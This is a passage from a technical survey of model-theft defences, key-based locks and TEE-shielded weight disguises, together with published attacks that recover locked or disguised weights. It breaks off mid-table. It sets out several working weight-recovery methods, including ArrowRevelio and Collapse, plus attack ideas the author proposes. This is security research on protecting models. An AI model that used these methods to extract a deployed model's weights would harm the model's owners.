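*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2021) moves the shuffle inside the network, to the hidden values at one of its stages. A block there has 64 to 512 channels instead of three colours, so even M = 2 allows many more keys. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for five such models and for image shuffling at the same block size. The last three columns show the accuracy a thief reached by fine-tuning on 100, 500 or 1,000 images.

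| Location of the key | Right key | Wrong key | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 94.8 | 10.7 | 18.5 | 55.4 | 69.4 |
| Stage 1 | 95.4 | 9.6 | 22.4 | 66.9 | 78.5 |
| Stage 2 | 95.2 | 10.6 | 21.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 |
| Stage 3 | 95.4 | 10.2 | 20.8 | 74.6 | 81.0 |
| Stage 4 | 95.2 | 11.4 | 87.4 | 73.3 | 94.6 |
| Input image | 94.8 | 36.6 | 33.9 | 70.7 | 78.0 |

Moving the key inward makes wrong keys much less useful, but a thief with 1,000 pictures, 2% of the training set, still gets most of the accuracy back. Stage 4 has the most possible keys, 2,048!, and the weakest lock. Little of the network comes after that stage, so there is little for the thief to repair, and 100 pictures were enough for 87.4%. (The lower score with 500 pictures suggests that these runs were unstable.)

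The researchers also tried to recover the key itself. Their search swapped two entries of a guessed key at a time and kept each swap that improved accuracy. Accuracy reached 89.3% at stage 4 and 50.1% at stage 3, but no more than 24% at the earlier positions. Against the image transformations at M = 4, it reached 25.7% for shuffling, 37.4% for flipping and 81.0% for encryption.

The flipping result probably overstates the lock's strength. Swapping two entries never changes how many values the key flips, so the search can find the right key only if its starting key flips the right number. Changing one entry at a time would avoid this problem and need only 48 trials per pass through the key.

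The threat from fine-tuning also depends on what the thief trains the model to do. In the 2020 paper, the thief invented a new key and retrained the model to accept it. With 1,000 pictures, this raised accuracy to only 46.5% at M = 2, compared with 78.0% for the same transformation and number of pictures in the later test. The later paper describes a thief who wants to remove the key, so the researchers presumably fine-tuned on ordinary pictures, which a real thief would also prefer. With 100 pictures, the forged key gave 18.6% accuracy, well below the 34.4% from feeding ordinary pictures to the untouched model. The forged key worked fairly well with enough data, and MaungMaung and Kiya report 86.3% with 10,000 pictures at M = 4.

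A less demanding attack would keep the network's weights fixed. At M = 4, the shuffling key is equivalent to one 48 × 48 matrix applied to every block, so a thief could put a trainable matrix of that size in front of the network and fit its 2,304 entries to a small labelled set. None of the three papers tests this attack.

A locked model can also be a useful starting point for another task. MaungMaung and Kiya fine-tuned locked CIFAR-100 models for CIFAR-10. The models locked by shuffling and by flipping both reached about 83.5% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for an unlocked model.

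Legitimate fine-tuning can damage a lock as well. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that existing locks are designed for fixed weights, so protection degrades when a customer adapts the model after delivery. Its method, ADALOC, confines authorised updates to the weights that form the key. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025), a trigger patch in the picture unlocks the model, and a theorem implies that the lock still works if fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. The theorem doesn't cover larger changes, which a thief could make when training the model to break the lock.

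### Passport layers

Another approach is to leave a few essential numbers out of the model file. A normalisation layer in an image network usually multiplies each channel by a learned scale γ and adds a learned bias β. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019) replaced it with a passport layer, which computes both from a secret passport s and the weights W of the preceding convolution:

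γ = Avg(W ∗ s_γ), β = Avg(W ∗ s_β)

Here ∗ is convolution and Avg averages each channel. A wrong passport gives the wrong scales and biases. In a comparison by MaungMaung and Kiya, a passport-protected model scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 with its genuine passport and 70% with a reverse-engineered one.

*Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes a more successful attack that doesn't search for the passport. A thief needs only working scales and biases, which amount to 128 missing numbers for a layer with 64 channels. The researchers, who had no part in designing the scheme, put ordinary normalisation layers back, set every scale to 1 and every bias to 0, and trained these values while leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

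Scales rarely change sign when they are trained directly, and this had protected the scheme against earlier attacks. Chen and colleagues made sign changes easier by passing the scales through a small extra network. They came within 2% of the accuracy that authorised users get, using less than 10% of the training data, or at most 5,000 images for CIFAR-10.

Their task was also harder than theft, because they wanted to claim ownership of the model and so needed forged values that differed clearly from the real ones. Someone who only wants to use the model can accept any values that work.

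### Recurrent networks and the no-key test

Tan, Wong and Chan (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, applied the idea to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Their Gatekeeper reads a secret sequence of word vectors k alongside the input and computes a gate at each step:

g_t = σ(W_k k_t + W_h h′_{t−1} + b)

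The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, h′ is the hidden state that the key produces, and b is a bias. The network multiplies its ordinary hidden state by the gate g_t. With the genuine key, the gate stays close to 1, so the state passes through almost unchanged. A counterfeit key gives smaller values, so information is gradually lost along the sequence. If every gate were 0.9, for example, only about 35% of a signal would remain after ten steps.

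The tests covered sorting questions into six types (TREC-6), translating English to French (WMT14), and recognizing handwritten digits that the model reads pixel by pixel. Wrong-key results are averages over 50 keys.

| Task and model | Metric | Unprotected | Right key | Wrong key | No key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-6, BiLSTM | accuracy | 87.9 | 86.9 | 76.0 | 86.7 |
| TREC-6, BiGRU | accuracy | 88.5 | 87.6 | 84.1 | 87.5 |
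| WMT14, Seq2Seq | BLEU (text overlap) | 29.3 | 29.7 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Digits, LSTM | accuracy | 98.4 | 98.4 | 18.4 | 98.4 |

The damage from a wrong key is small for short questions and severe for the digits, which are sequences of 784 pixels. It also grows within a single translation. For "the technology is there to do it", the model with a counterfeit key began correctly with "la technologie" and then produced French function words that don't form a sentence. These results fit the design, although the tasks differ in more than length.

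However, the last column shows that the tested models aren't locked. Tan and colleagues trained them to work both with and without the gate, so a thief can switch it off. They chose this design because the owner keeps the key and uses it only to prove ownership. They also describe a private version that requires the key for ordinary use, but they didn't include it in their experiments. The wrong-key scores therefore don't measure how well Gatekeeper would prevent theft.

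*DNNShield* (Stang, Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2024) also proves ownership, and its key is public. It inserts fixed layers into the network before training, and the rest of the network learns to work with them. A Hadamard layer multiplies each hidden value by a random constant between −1 and 1. A permutation layer shifts the values within each channel by a fixed number of places. Anyone may run the model with its published constants, but removing or changing them ruins the accuracy, so a thief has to keep the layers that prove ownership.

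ResNet-18 scored 98.9% on CIFAR-10 without these layers and 97.8% with either type, a loss that Stang and colleagues call negligible. However, they calculated these scores on the training and test pictures together, and test pictures make up a sixth of the total. If the layers didn't affect accuracy on the training pictures, they lowered it on the test pictures by about 6.6 points.

They also put Hadamard layers in a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Accuracy was 83.45% and fell by around 70 percentage points with random keys. The paper gives 83.45% as the accuracy both of the unprotected model and of the model with protection layers, so how much accuracy the layers remove is unknown.

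### Keys that cancel

Vision transformers also allow the owner to shuffle pixels with a key without retraining the model. The model first multiplies each patch by an embedding matrix E, so the owner can reorder the rows of E to match the shuffled pixels, which cancels the effect of the shuffle. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (Sueyoshi, Nishikawa and Kiya, 2026) applies this method to ViTDet, which locates objects in photographs. The method was meant to hide the photographs from a server, but it would also stop a thief who had the transformed model without the key, because ordinary photographs would not match the reordered E.

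On the COCO dataset, average precision, the standard score from 0 to 100, fell from 51.4 to 50.1, from 55.5 to 54.5 and from 56.6 to 55.8 for the three model sizes. When the researchers scrambled only the pictures, all three scores were below 1. They attribute the small losses to JPEG compression of the pictures, since mathematically there should be none. Shuffling 16 × 16 blocks had lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 18 points. The tasks and metrics are different, but a key whose effect cancels out has an advantage over one that the network must learn to compensate for.

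The secret permutation can also be easier to find. Sueyoshi and colleagues did not test any attacks, but all three of their models are public, so a server could recover the permutation by comparing the 768 rows of the disguised embedding matrix E with the published rows. The same attack works on a plain vocabulary permutation.

The hardware lock HPNN, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2020, also uses keys that cancel. A secret bit for each protected neuron determines whether the chip flips the sign of that neuron's weighted sum. Flipping the sign is the same as negating the neuron's weights, so training can compensate perfectly. According to *Preventing AI Misuse*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, small image models kept their accuracy with the right key and lost 70–80% with a wrong one. A thief with a small fraction of the training data could easily restore high accuracy.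 But the designers reported that training from random weights worked better than fine-tuning the locked ones, in which case the stolen weights gave the thief no advantage.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, found that sign flips barely affect large language models. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and wrong HPNN keys caused only slight degradation in most configurations. A few neurons with unusually large values matter far more than the rest in such models, so *LLA* locks those. It works in the feed-forward step of one layer:

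Y = σ(XW₁P) · R · K · (KᵀRᵀPᵀW₂)

W₁ and W₂ are the original weight matrices, and σ is now the activation function. P moves the most influential neurons to the front, R spreads their influence evenly over many coordinates, and the key K shuffles those coordinates in groups of 16. The owner ships W₁P, R and the product in the last brackets. K stays in tamper-proof hardware on an AI accelerator, which applies it during the computation.

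With the right key, the secret matrices cancel out, so the model loses no accuracy apart from rounding error. Wrong keys made all four tested models unusable in every configuration. The owner doesn't need to retrain the model, and a 7,168-bit key adds less than 0.1% to the computation. The accelerator has to protect only the key, unlike a trusted execution environment (TEE) that runs part of the model.

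Li and colleagues then tested the lock against an attacker who has the shipped weights and can query an unlocked copy. Their strongest attack used gradient descent to search for K for up to two hours on one GPU. It got at most 86% of positions right when *LLA* protected 256 neurons, and at most 38% when it protected 8,192. Guessing would get about 6%. When they replaced the shuffle with HPNN's sign flips, the attack recovered the entire key of one model. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't restore an *LLA* model's original function, but someone trying to steal a valuable model could search for much longer than two hours.

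The paper argues that fine-tuning with a wrong key could take more resources than training from scratch, but didn't test this. It concedes that a thief with enough computing power could train a replacement for the whole locked block by imitating the unlocked model.

A thief may not need that much computing power if the owner fine-tuned the model from a public checkpoint, a case the paper doesn't consider. The thief could find P by matching the columns of W₁P to those of the public W₁, then apply P and the shipped R to the public W₂. The result should contain nearly the same rows as the shipped matrix in a different order, and that order is the key. To prevent this, fine-tuning would have to change the rows enough to make them hard to match.

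## Hidden weights on a user's device and what they cost

*LLA* needs a special accelerator to apply its key. Ordinary laptops and phones don't have one, but many have a small TEE and a much faster graphics chip (GPU) that the device's owner controls. In their survey of AI on mobile devices, Huang and colleagues list privacy, low delay and offline use as the reasons to run models there. To run a model on the device without giving away its weights, a company can have the GPU multiply by disguised weights and the TEE correct the results.

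This arrangement, called TEE-shielded partition, barely reduces accuracy unless the designer also retrains the model. It makes the model slower, and the published timings depend heavily on the software surrounding the weight transformation.

### Who computes what

A TEE on a consumer device is slow because it has no GPU of its own and little protected memory. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues) gives 128 MB as the typical memory limit, while BERT-base takes about 440 MB in 32-bit numbers. It reports that running a whole model inside the TEE took 112 times as long. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites a slowdown of up to 50 times. The data-centre GPUs that run protected models at nearly full speed have built-in isolation, which consumer GPUs lack.

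*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that multiplications by weights make up about 66% of a transformer's operations, and attention's products between tokens about 25%. Everything else, such as normalisation, softmax and activation functions, makes up less than 8%. The TEE therefore keeps these smaller operations and sends the large multiplications to the GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), which describes an attack on a variant of this design, calls such splitting the mainstream approach.

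For a layer with weights W, the TEE or the owner's server first prepares a disguised matrix W̃ and places it in ordinary memory. When the user enters a text, the TEE sends the GPU the layer's input X, which has one row per token. The GPU returns XW̃. The TEE corrects this to XW, applies the next normalisation or activation, and sends the GPU the next layer's input. BERT-base has 12 blocks with six large weight matrices each, so one text needs dozens of these exchanges.

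The inputs need protection too. If the GPU saw the true input of every layer, the device's owner could compare each layer's input with the next layer's and solve for the weights in between. Many designs therefore add a fresh random mask to X, as in the TEE method for hiding prompts. This adds little computation at run time because the TEE chooses the mask and can work out its effect in advance.

### Why a random mask saves no work

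The same trick fails for the weights. If the TEE adds a matrix R of random numbers to W, the GPU computes X(W + R), and the TEE has to subtract XR to recover XW. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this mask as exact and strongly secure, but self-defeating. Computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so using the GPU saves the TEE no work.

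For 768 tokens and a 768 × 768 weight matrix, each product takes about 453 million multiplications. The TEE can't compute XR in advance because the product depends on the user's text. The mask also needs as much protected memory as the weights, which Xiong and colleagues estimate at several gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

### Four disguises that are cheap to undo

Designers therefore use masks and matrices with a simple structure. Zhou and colleagues find four kinds in the existing designs. In the table, X has m rows and n columns, and W is n × n. The last column gives the correction time Zhou and colleagues measured for m = n = 768.

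| Building block | Disguised weights | Correction in the TEE | Arithmetic | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask | W + S, where S is nearly all zeros | subtract XS | m for each nonzero entry of S | 7.4 |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ, where A and B have only r columns | subtract (XA)Bᵀ | about 2mnr | 5.9 (r = 2) |
| Column permutation | WΠ | put the columns back in order | none | 4.1 |
| Column scaling | WD, where D multiplies column i by dᵢ | divide column i by dᵢ | mn divisions | 0.9 |

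With r = 2, the low-rank correction takes about 2.4 million multiplications instead of 453 million. Every correction still took longer than the GPU's own multiplication, which took about 0.25 milliseconds. Reordering columns requires no arithmetic, but it took nearly five times as long as scaling them because the TEE has to move all the numbers in memory.

For example, let x = (3, 1) and W = [1 2 4; 0 3 1], so the correct answer is xW = (3, 9, 13). The key holder multiplies the three columns by 2, 5 and 0.5, which gives [2 10 2; 0 15 0.5], and then moves the last column to the front. The GPU holds [2 2 10; 0.5 0 15] and returns (6.5, 6, 45). The TEE moves the first number back to the end, giving (6, 45, 6.5), and divides by 2, 5 and 0.5 to get (3, 9, 13).

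A low-rank mask works just as well on this matrix. Let A be the column (1, 2) and Bᵀ the row (1, 0, 2). The GPU then holds W + ABᵀ = [2 2 6; 2 3 5] and returns (8, 9, 23). The TEE computes the number xA = 5, multiplies it by the row to get (5, 0, 10), and subtracts that from the GPU's output to recover (3, 9, 13). The mask changes four of the six weights, but the TEE never multiplies by a full matrix.

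### Six designs and their common form

NNSplitter uses a sparse mask. It alters about 0.002% of the weights, or roughly 12 in a 768 × 768 matrix, and keeps the original values in the TEE. Soter multiplies a whole matrix by one secret number. It also keeps some layers entirely inside the TEE, about 20% in the versions other teams tested.

TransLinkGuard gives each transformer layer its own permutation, and the TEE reorders the hidden states between layers. For most matrices, TransLinkGuard permutes rows instead of columns, which is the same as permuting the columns of the transposed matrix. It sets the first permutation to the identity, which, going by the paper's formulas, leaves the first layer's attention weights in their original order.

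TSQP is for quantised models, which store weights as small integers along with a scale that converts them back. It keeps the scale in the TEE and retrains the model so that the stored weights look less like the public checkpoint. LoRO builds low-rank masks for all layers from a few shared factors, which reduces the protected memory from gigabytes to megabytes.

Wang and colleagues' ArrowCloak combines three of the blocks. It scales each column of W, adds a secret multiple of one hidden column v to each, and shuffles the result. The hidden column is a random combination of W's columns. To undo the mask, the TEE computes Xv once and subtracts the right multiple of it from each column of the output.

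| Design | Disguised weights | Key while the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | W + S | fixed |
| Soter | μW | changes |
| TransLinkGuard | WΠ | fixed |
| TSQP | W′/s, where W′ is the retrained matrix | fixed |
| LoRO | W + ABᵀ | changes |
| ArrowCloak | (WD + vq)Π, where q is a row of secret numbers | changes |

Zhou and colleagues prove that any short sequence of the four blocks, in any order, can be written in one form. They first multiply out the brackets. A low-rank mask remains low-rank after scaling or shuffling, and a sparse mask keeps the same number of nonzero entries. Masks of the same kind add up to a single mask, whose rank or number of nonzero entries is at most the sum of those of the original masks.

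The next step is to merge the multipliers. Two permutations in a row make one permutation, and two scalings make one scaling. If a permutation comes before a scaling, they can swap places because ΠD = D′Π, where D′ has the same numbers as D in a different order. This leaves

WDΠ + S* + L*

where S* is sparse and L* is low-rank. Since DΠ has an inverse, it can be taken outside the bracket:

(W + S + L)DΠ, with S = S*(DΠ)⁻¹ and L = L*(DΠ)⁻¹

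ArrowCloak fits this form with S = 0 and L = vqD⁻¹. The result means that repeating or reordering these blocks never produces a new kind of transformation. For example, scaling, shuffling, masking and shuffling again gives a matrix that could also be produced by using each block once.

The formula covers only changes to the weight matrices, so it leaves out Soter's shielded layers and the noise that TransLinkGuard adds to hidden states. It also excludes transformations that take much more computation in the TEE to undo, such as GroupCover's mixing of groups of columns. Zhou and colleagues propose an extended form with two more blocks.

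### Amulet's dense masks

All six designs return to the TEE repeatedly as the model runs. Mao and colleagues' *Amulet* avoids this by using dense secret matrices that cancel from one layer to the next, so the GPU can continue without correction. A second secret matrix multiplies the input on the left to mix or shuffle its rows. The TEE only disguises the input at the start and reads the result at the end.

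Dense masks don't commute with activation functions, so before each activation the GPU uses matrices prepared by the TEE to replace the masks with shuffles. It also expands every value x into a block of multiples of x to obscure the true values. ReLU preserves positive multiples, so the GPU can reverse the expansion afterwards. GELU doesn't preserve them, so each block includes x itself, and another prepared matrix selects that entry.

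For layer normalisation, Amulet multiplies a token's vector by one secret number and adds another to every coordinate. Normalisation cancels both changes, just as it removed the glide reflections in *SentinelLMs*. According to the published formula, the GPU then holds normalised hidden states disguised only by a shuffle.

### Effects on accuracy

If the TEE undoes the disguise exactly, the score should not change apart from rounding. Li and colleagues tested TransLinkGuard with five models on four tasks each, and accuracy was identical to two decimals in 17 of the 20 cases. The table shows the other three cases and a selection of the generation tasks, in per cent.

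| Model and task | Original | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 94.03 | 94.01 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 87.77 | 87.78 |
| GPT-2, SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 55.60 | 55.58 |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K (mathematics) | 42.68 | 42.68 |
| LLaMA2-7B, Spider (code generation) | 35.81 | 35.81 |
| ChatGLM-6B, PubMedQA (medical questions) | 69.50 | 69.50 |

They attribute the differences to limited numerical precision, which is plausible for MNLI and SQuAD, where the differences amount to one or two answers. One answer on the usual 872 SST-2 validation sentences changes accuracy by 0.11 points, so the SST-2 figure must come from a larger test set or an average of several runs. Either way, the loss is negligible. Xiong and colleagues also report no accuracy loss for LoRO, which needs no retraining.

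Mao and colleagues compared TSQP with Amulet on three image models and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. TSQP was less accurate than the unprotected model in all six cases, by 0.16 to 0.52 points. With 10,000 test pictures per set, any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop in all six cases probably reflects a real loss. TSQP's retraining rewards weights that differ from the public ones. Wang and colleagues note that making this reward too large hurts accuracy, which limits how much the retraining can hide.

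Amulet matched the original accuracy to two decimals in all six cases. It also left the predicted class unchanged in tests on 12 models, including BERT and four sizes of GPT-2. But rounding errors grew with model size, reaching 0.017 in the output scores of GPT-2 XL. Mao and colleagues added a normalisation step after the last layer, which brought the error below one millionth. Because this step rescales both the scores and their errors, the smaller number overstates the improvement. The step also changes the probabilities that a text generator samples from, unless the TEE reverses the scaling.

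ArrowCloak could be more sensitive to rounding, because Wang and colleagues draw its secret multipliers from the integers below a large prime. Near 30,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point values are about 0.002 apart, so a weight of 0.03 within a masked value of that size keeps barely one significant digit. The key's range therefore has to suit the number format, even though the masking cancels exactly in the formula.

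### Effects on speed

Wang and colleagues timed complete models on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor and a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card. The TEE was Intel SGX, which Intel has since dropped from its consumer processors. The table gives milliseconds per input. BERT-base and GPT-2 share a column because their blocks have the same structure.

| Method | ViT-Base (images) | BERT-base and GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL |
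|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE | 778 | 1,779 | 23,290 |
| ArrowCloak | 324 | 725 | 6,394 |
| TSQP | 230 | 493 | 4,382 |
| Slalom, which splits the work but leaves the weights readable | 227 | 485 | 4,341 |

ArrowCloak was 2.4 to 3.6 times as fast as running everything in the TEE, with the largest gain for the largest model. It took about 50% longer than Slalom, while TSQP took only 1–2% longer. Corrections took 41% of ArrowCloak's running time and GPU computation only 16%, so an unprotected model would probably run several times faster than ArrowCloak.

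Zhou and colleagues measured a much longer running time. In their prototype, a single BERT block under ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds, including 461 for corrections, 390 for moving data and 67 for applying the disguise. The GPU ran for only 6 milliseconds. Twelve blocks would take about 11 seconds, roughly 15 times as long as the whole model took in the other team's test.

Most of that difference probably comes from the prototype, which ran Python inside Occlum, a system that lets ordinary programs run in SGX, and exchanged data with the GPU process through sockets. It also used 768 tokens, although BERT accepts at most 512. In a feed-forward step of BERT's usual size, the hidden states for 768 tokens take up about 24 MB. A normal connection to a graphics card can carry that in a few milliseconds, but the prototype needed 139. The full form (W + S + L)DΠ took 856 milliseconds, less than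 ArrowCloak, even though it includes an extra mask, so differences of that size between schemes mean little.

Li and colleagues counted TransLinkGuard's operations rather than timing it on hardware, and found that the TEE performed less than 0.1% of the model's total. That count is a poor guide to the delay a user would notice, because a permutation involves almost no arithmetic but can still be slow to undo. In Zhou and colleagues' test, undoing one took about 18 times as long as the GPU's multiplication.

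Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected model on a laptop with a Core i7-10870H processor and a GeForce RTX 2070 Super. It was about 2.2 times as fast as the best earlier method tested. Mao and colleagues report that image models ran 8 to 9 times as fast with Amulet as they did entirely inside the TEE. They give no such figure for the transformers because those didn't fit in the laptop's protected memory.

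These times exclude preparation. Disguising BERT-base took 4.2 seconds, and each later input needed another 0.7 seconds to make fresh masks. The device can make these masks while idle, but someone who uses the model continuously would eventually have to wait for them. The disguised model also takes up more storage. ResNet-152, an image model, grew from 223 to 677 MB.

Xiong and colleagues tested LoRO on both SGX and TrustZone, the TEE found in many phones, and report 1.49 times the normal delay. This isn't directly comparable to ArrowCloak's extra half, which Wang and colleagues measured against Slalom, already much slower than an unprotected model. Wang, Guan and colleagues, in *SLIM*, say the more secure designs are slow because they exchange data with the TEE frequently, and describe the fast ones as insecure. Another option is to make the TEE itself more capable. Wang, Shi and colleagues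 (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, propose a system for running a whole language model under TrustZone's protection.

### Changing the key during use

If the key never changes, an attacker can record the exchanges between the TEE and the GPU for months and combine them to work out how the weights are disguised. Soter, LoRO and ArrowCloak therefore replace the key from time to time. The TEE disguises the same weights again with new random numbers, so an attacker who needs many observations under one key has to start over.

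Changing the key doesn't stop an attacker from using weights they have already recovered, because the original weights are the same under every key. Someone who saved an old disguised copy can also recover the weights from it if they later find the key it was made with. Each key change requires the TEE to rewrite every weight in the disguised layers, about 1.5 billion of them for GPT-2 XL.

Amulet changes the masks in its key for every input and every activation function but keeps the matrices that disguise the weights, so the large weight files stay the same.

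Changing the key often may even make the weights easier to steal. Zhou and colleagues point out that each new key gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights, and that comparing versions can reveal information that a single version does not.

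## Attacks that recover hidden weights

Disguised weights alone are of little use to an attacker. But with a public checkpoint and a little extra information, researchers have built surrogates nearly as accurate as the original models from weights disguised by NNSplitter, TransLinkGuard, TSQP, LoRO and ArrowCloak. Some of these attacks compare versions of the weights disguised with different keys, or use a small set of labelled examples. One attack needs no public checkpoint, but the attacker must be able to send chosen values to the TEE.

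Because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, a public checkpoint gives the attacker a rough copy of every secret matrix.

### Matching weights to a public checkpoint

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five ways of dividing an image network between a trusted execution environment (TEE) and a GPU. One of them, ShadowNet, adds random masks to the network's filters, then shuffles the masked filters together with the masks. The attack subtracts every item in the shuffled set from every other. If two items contain the same mask, the mask cancels and leaves the small numbers typical of real weights. Otherwise the difference is about as large as the masks, and the attacker discards it.

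This recovers the filters but not their order. To find the order, the attacker matches each recovered filter to the most similar filter in the same layer of the public model and copies its position. This gave the correct position for more than 95% of filters. The attacker then trains the surrogate on examples labelled by the protected model. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the surrogates' accuracy averaged 4.28 times the black-box reference, the same as for unprotected models.

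Zhang and colleagues argue that if an owner trains the whole model on private data before dividing it, every part contains private information. Their design, TEESlice, leaves the public checkpoint unchanged on the GPU and trains small additions that stay inside the TEE. The GPU therefore holds no secret weights, and an attacker has no transformation to reverse. This design reduced the ratio to 1.23.

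Wang and colleagues, who designed ArrowCloak, also developed an attack called ArrowMatch. It treats each column of a weight matrix as an arrow. Scaling and shuffling the columns changes the arrows' lengths and order but not their directions, and fine-tuning barely changes the directions. The attacker can therefore match each disguised column to the column of the public model with the most similar direction.

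In the earlier three-column example, the private weights are [1 2 4; 0 3 1] and the GPU holds [2 2 10; 0.5 0 15]. Suppose the public checkpoint has [1 2.1 3.9; 0.1 2.9 1.1]. The attacker matches each disguised column to the public column closest in direction, then rescales it to that public column's length.

| Disguised column | Angle | Closest public column | Angle | Attacker's estimate | Private column |
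|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 14° | (3.9, 1.1) | 16° | (3.93, 0.98) | (4, 1) |
| (2, 0) | 0° | (1, 0.1) | 6° | (1.00, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (10, 15) | 56° | (2.1, 2.9) | 54° | (1.99, 2.98) | (2, 3) |

The estimates are closer to the private weights than the public weights are. Matching is more reliable in a real model, where columns have hundreds of coordinates and unrelated directions are therefore nearly perpendicular. ArrowMatch then corrects the lengths by training on examples that the attacker labels by querying the protected model. TransLinkGuard and Soter leave every direction unchanged.

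Designers responded by hiding the directions with low-rank masks, as in LoRO and ArrowCloak. Xiong and colleagues report that an attacker's accuracy was 0.94 times the reference (presumably the black-box one) against LoRO, and at least 3.37 times the reference against earlier schemes.

### Removing ArrowCloak's mask

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that ArrowCloak reduced ArrowMatch to nearly the black-box level. It then presents ArrowRevelio, an attack that breaks ArrowCloak using only the public checkpoint and one disguised copy of the weights, without queries or labelled data.

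The attack works because ArrowCloak masks the columns with different multiples of the same hidden column, which shifts them all along one direction. The hidden column is long, so the disguised columns vary far more in this direction than in any other. A standard matrix decomposition finds the direction, with an error of 0.032 degrees in the worst layer of three tested models. The attacker removes that direction from both the public and the disguised weights, matches their columns by what remains, and then estimates each column's scale and mask.

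| Model and task | Original accuracy (%) | Recovered accuracy (%) | Same answer as original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 92.37 | 90.78 | 94.39 |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 91.63 | 91.86 | 99.54 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 90.83 | 91.06 | 97.94 |

The recovered BERT disagreed with the original on about four of SST-2's 872 validation sentences, and the attack took 12 seconds. Across these three models, a medical image model and two image generators, Liu and colleagues matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns. The copied generators were less exact. In the examples shown for one of them, the main subject stayed the same but details such as accessories and backgrounds changed.

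Liu and colleagues followed ArrowCloak's released code, which builds the hidden column with multipliers from 0 to 4. The scheme's description instead specifies integers below a large prime. Larger multipliers would probably not stop the attack, because they would make the mask larger in magnitude and easier to distinguish from the weights.

Wang and colleagues, who designed ArrowCloak, argued that undoing it amounts to solving learning with errors (LWE), which cryptographers believe is hard. In LWE, someone knows a random matrix A and the product As with small random errors added, and must find the secret s. To prove that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, they would have had to show that any fast attack on ArrowCloak also solves LWE. Instead, they rewrote ArrowCloak's equation as an LWE problem, which shows at most that someone who can solve LWE can break ArrowCloak.

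Liu and colleagues also found that the rewritten problem lacks the independent randomness that makes LWE hard, because the matrix and the errors depend on the same private weights. The designers had checked only whether the errors looked random enough. All 73 protected layers of BERT passed those checks, but the attack still matched every column.

One possible repair is to use more hidden columns. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT with the SST-2 dataset. The last column of the table gives the TEE's correction work as a share of the work of running all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

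| Hidden columns | Columns matched (%) | Same answer as original (%) | Work in the TEE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99.54 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 100 | 95.53 | 12.5 |
| 128 | 100 | 90.02 | 25 |
| 256 | 100 | 74.43 | 50 |
| 512 | 99.98 | 48.05 | 100 |

SST-2 has two labels, so 48% agreement is no better than guessing. But at that setting, correcting the GPU's results takes as much arithmetic as doing all the multiplications in the TEE. The copies get worse because the attack, judging by its formula, can only fill in the public checkpoint's values along the mask directions. The attack still recovers the correct order of nearly all columns, so an attacker with some labelled data could probably repair part of the damage.

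### Comparing several keys

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack on (W + S + L)DΠ, the common form that covers all six designs. It uses the public checkpoint and a set of labelled examples, at most 1% the size of the original training set, which the attacker collects by querying the protected model. To remove changing low-rank masks, it also needs at least four versions of the weights under different keys, which an owner provides by changing the key regularly.

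The common form has the same weakness as the simpler schemes because it largely preserves the directions of the original columns. Shuffling and scaling do not mix columns, a sparse mask leaves nearly all entries unchanged, and a low-rank mask affects only a few directions.

Collapse first matches columns across versions. Suppose the masks have rank 2 and the attacker picks 32 columns from each of two versions. If both groups come from the same 32 original columns, the 64 disguised columns contain only 36 independent directions, 32 from the weights and two from each mask. Each column in the second group without a match in the first adds one more direction. The attacker can therefore, without knowing the original order, swap columns until the count falls to 36.

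Next, the attacker looks for directions that appear in unrelated groups of columns. These directions must come from the masks, but removing them also removes part of the weights. Extra keys help the attacker because a second pair of versions has different masks and supplies the missing part. ArrowRevelio, with one version, has to fill that part in from the public checkpoint, while Collapse can recover the private values.

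Finally, the attacker matches the columns to the public checkpoint, as in ArrowMatch. The attacker then restores the public values of entries that the sparse mask appears to have changed, and fine-tunes on the labelled examples to correct the remaining errors. Zhou and colleagues assume that the sparse mask stays the same when the key changes. They outline a version for sparse masks that also change, but give no test results for it.

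The experiments tested BERT-base and two sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on MNLI, QNLI and SST-2, and ViT-Base on CIFAR-100. Each of the ten combinations of model and dataset used a single random seed. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Weight transformation | Disguised weights used directly | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.61 | 90.54 |
| LoRO | 41.07 | 90.63 |
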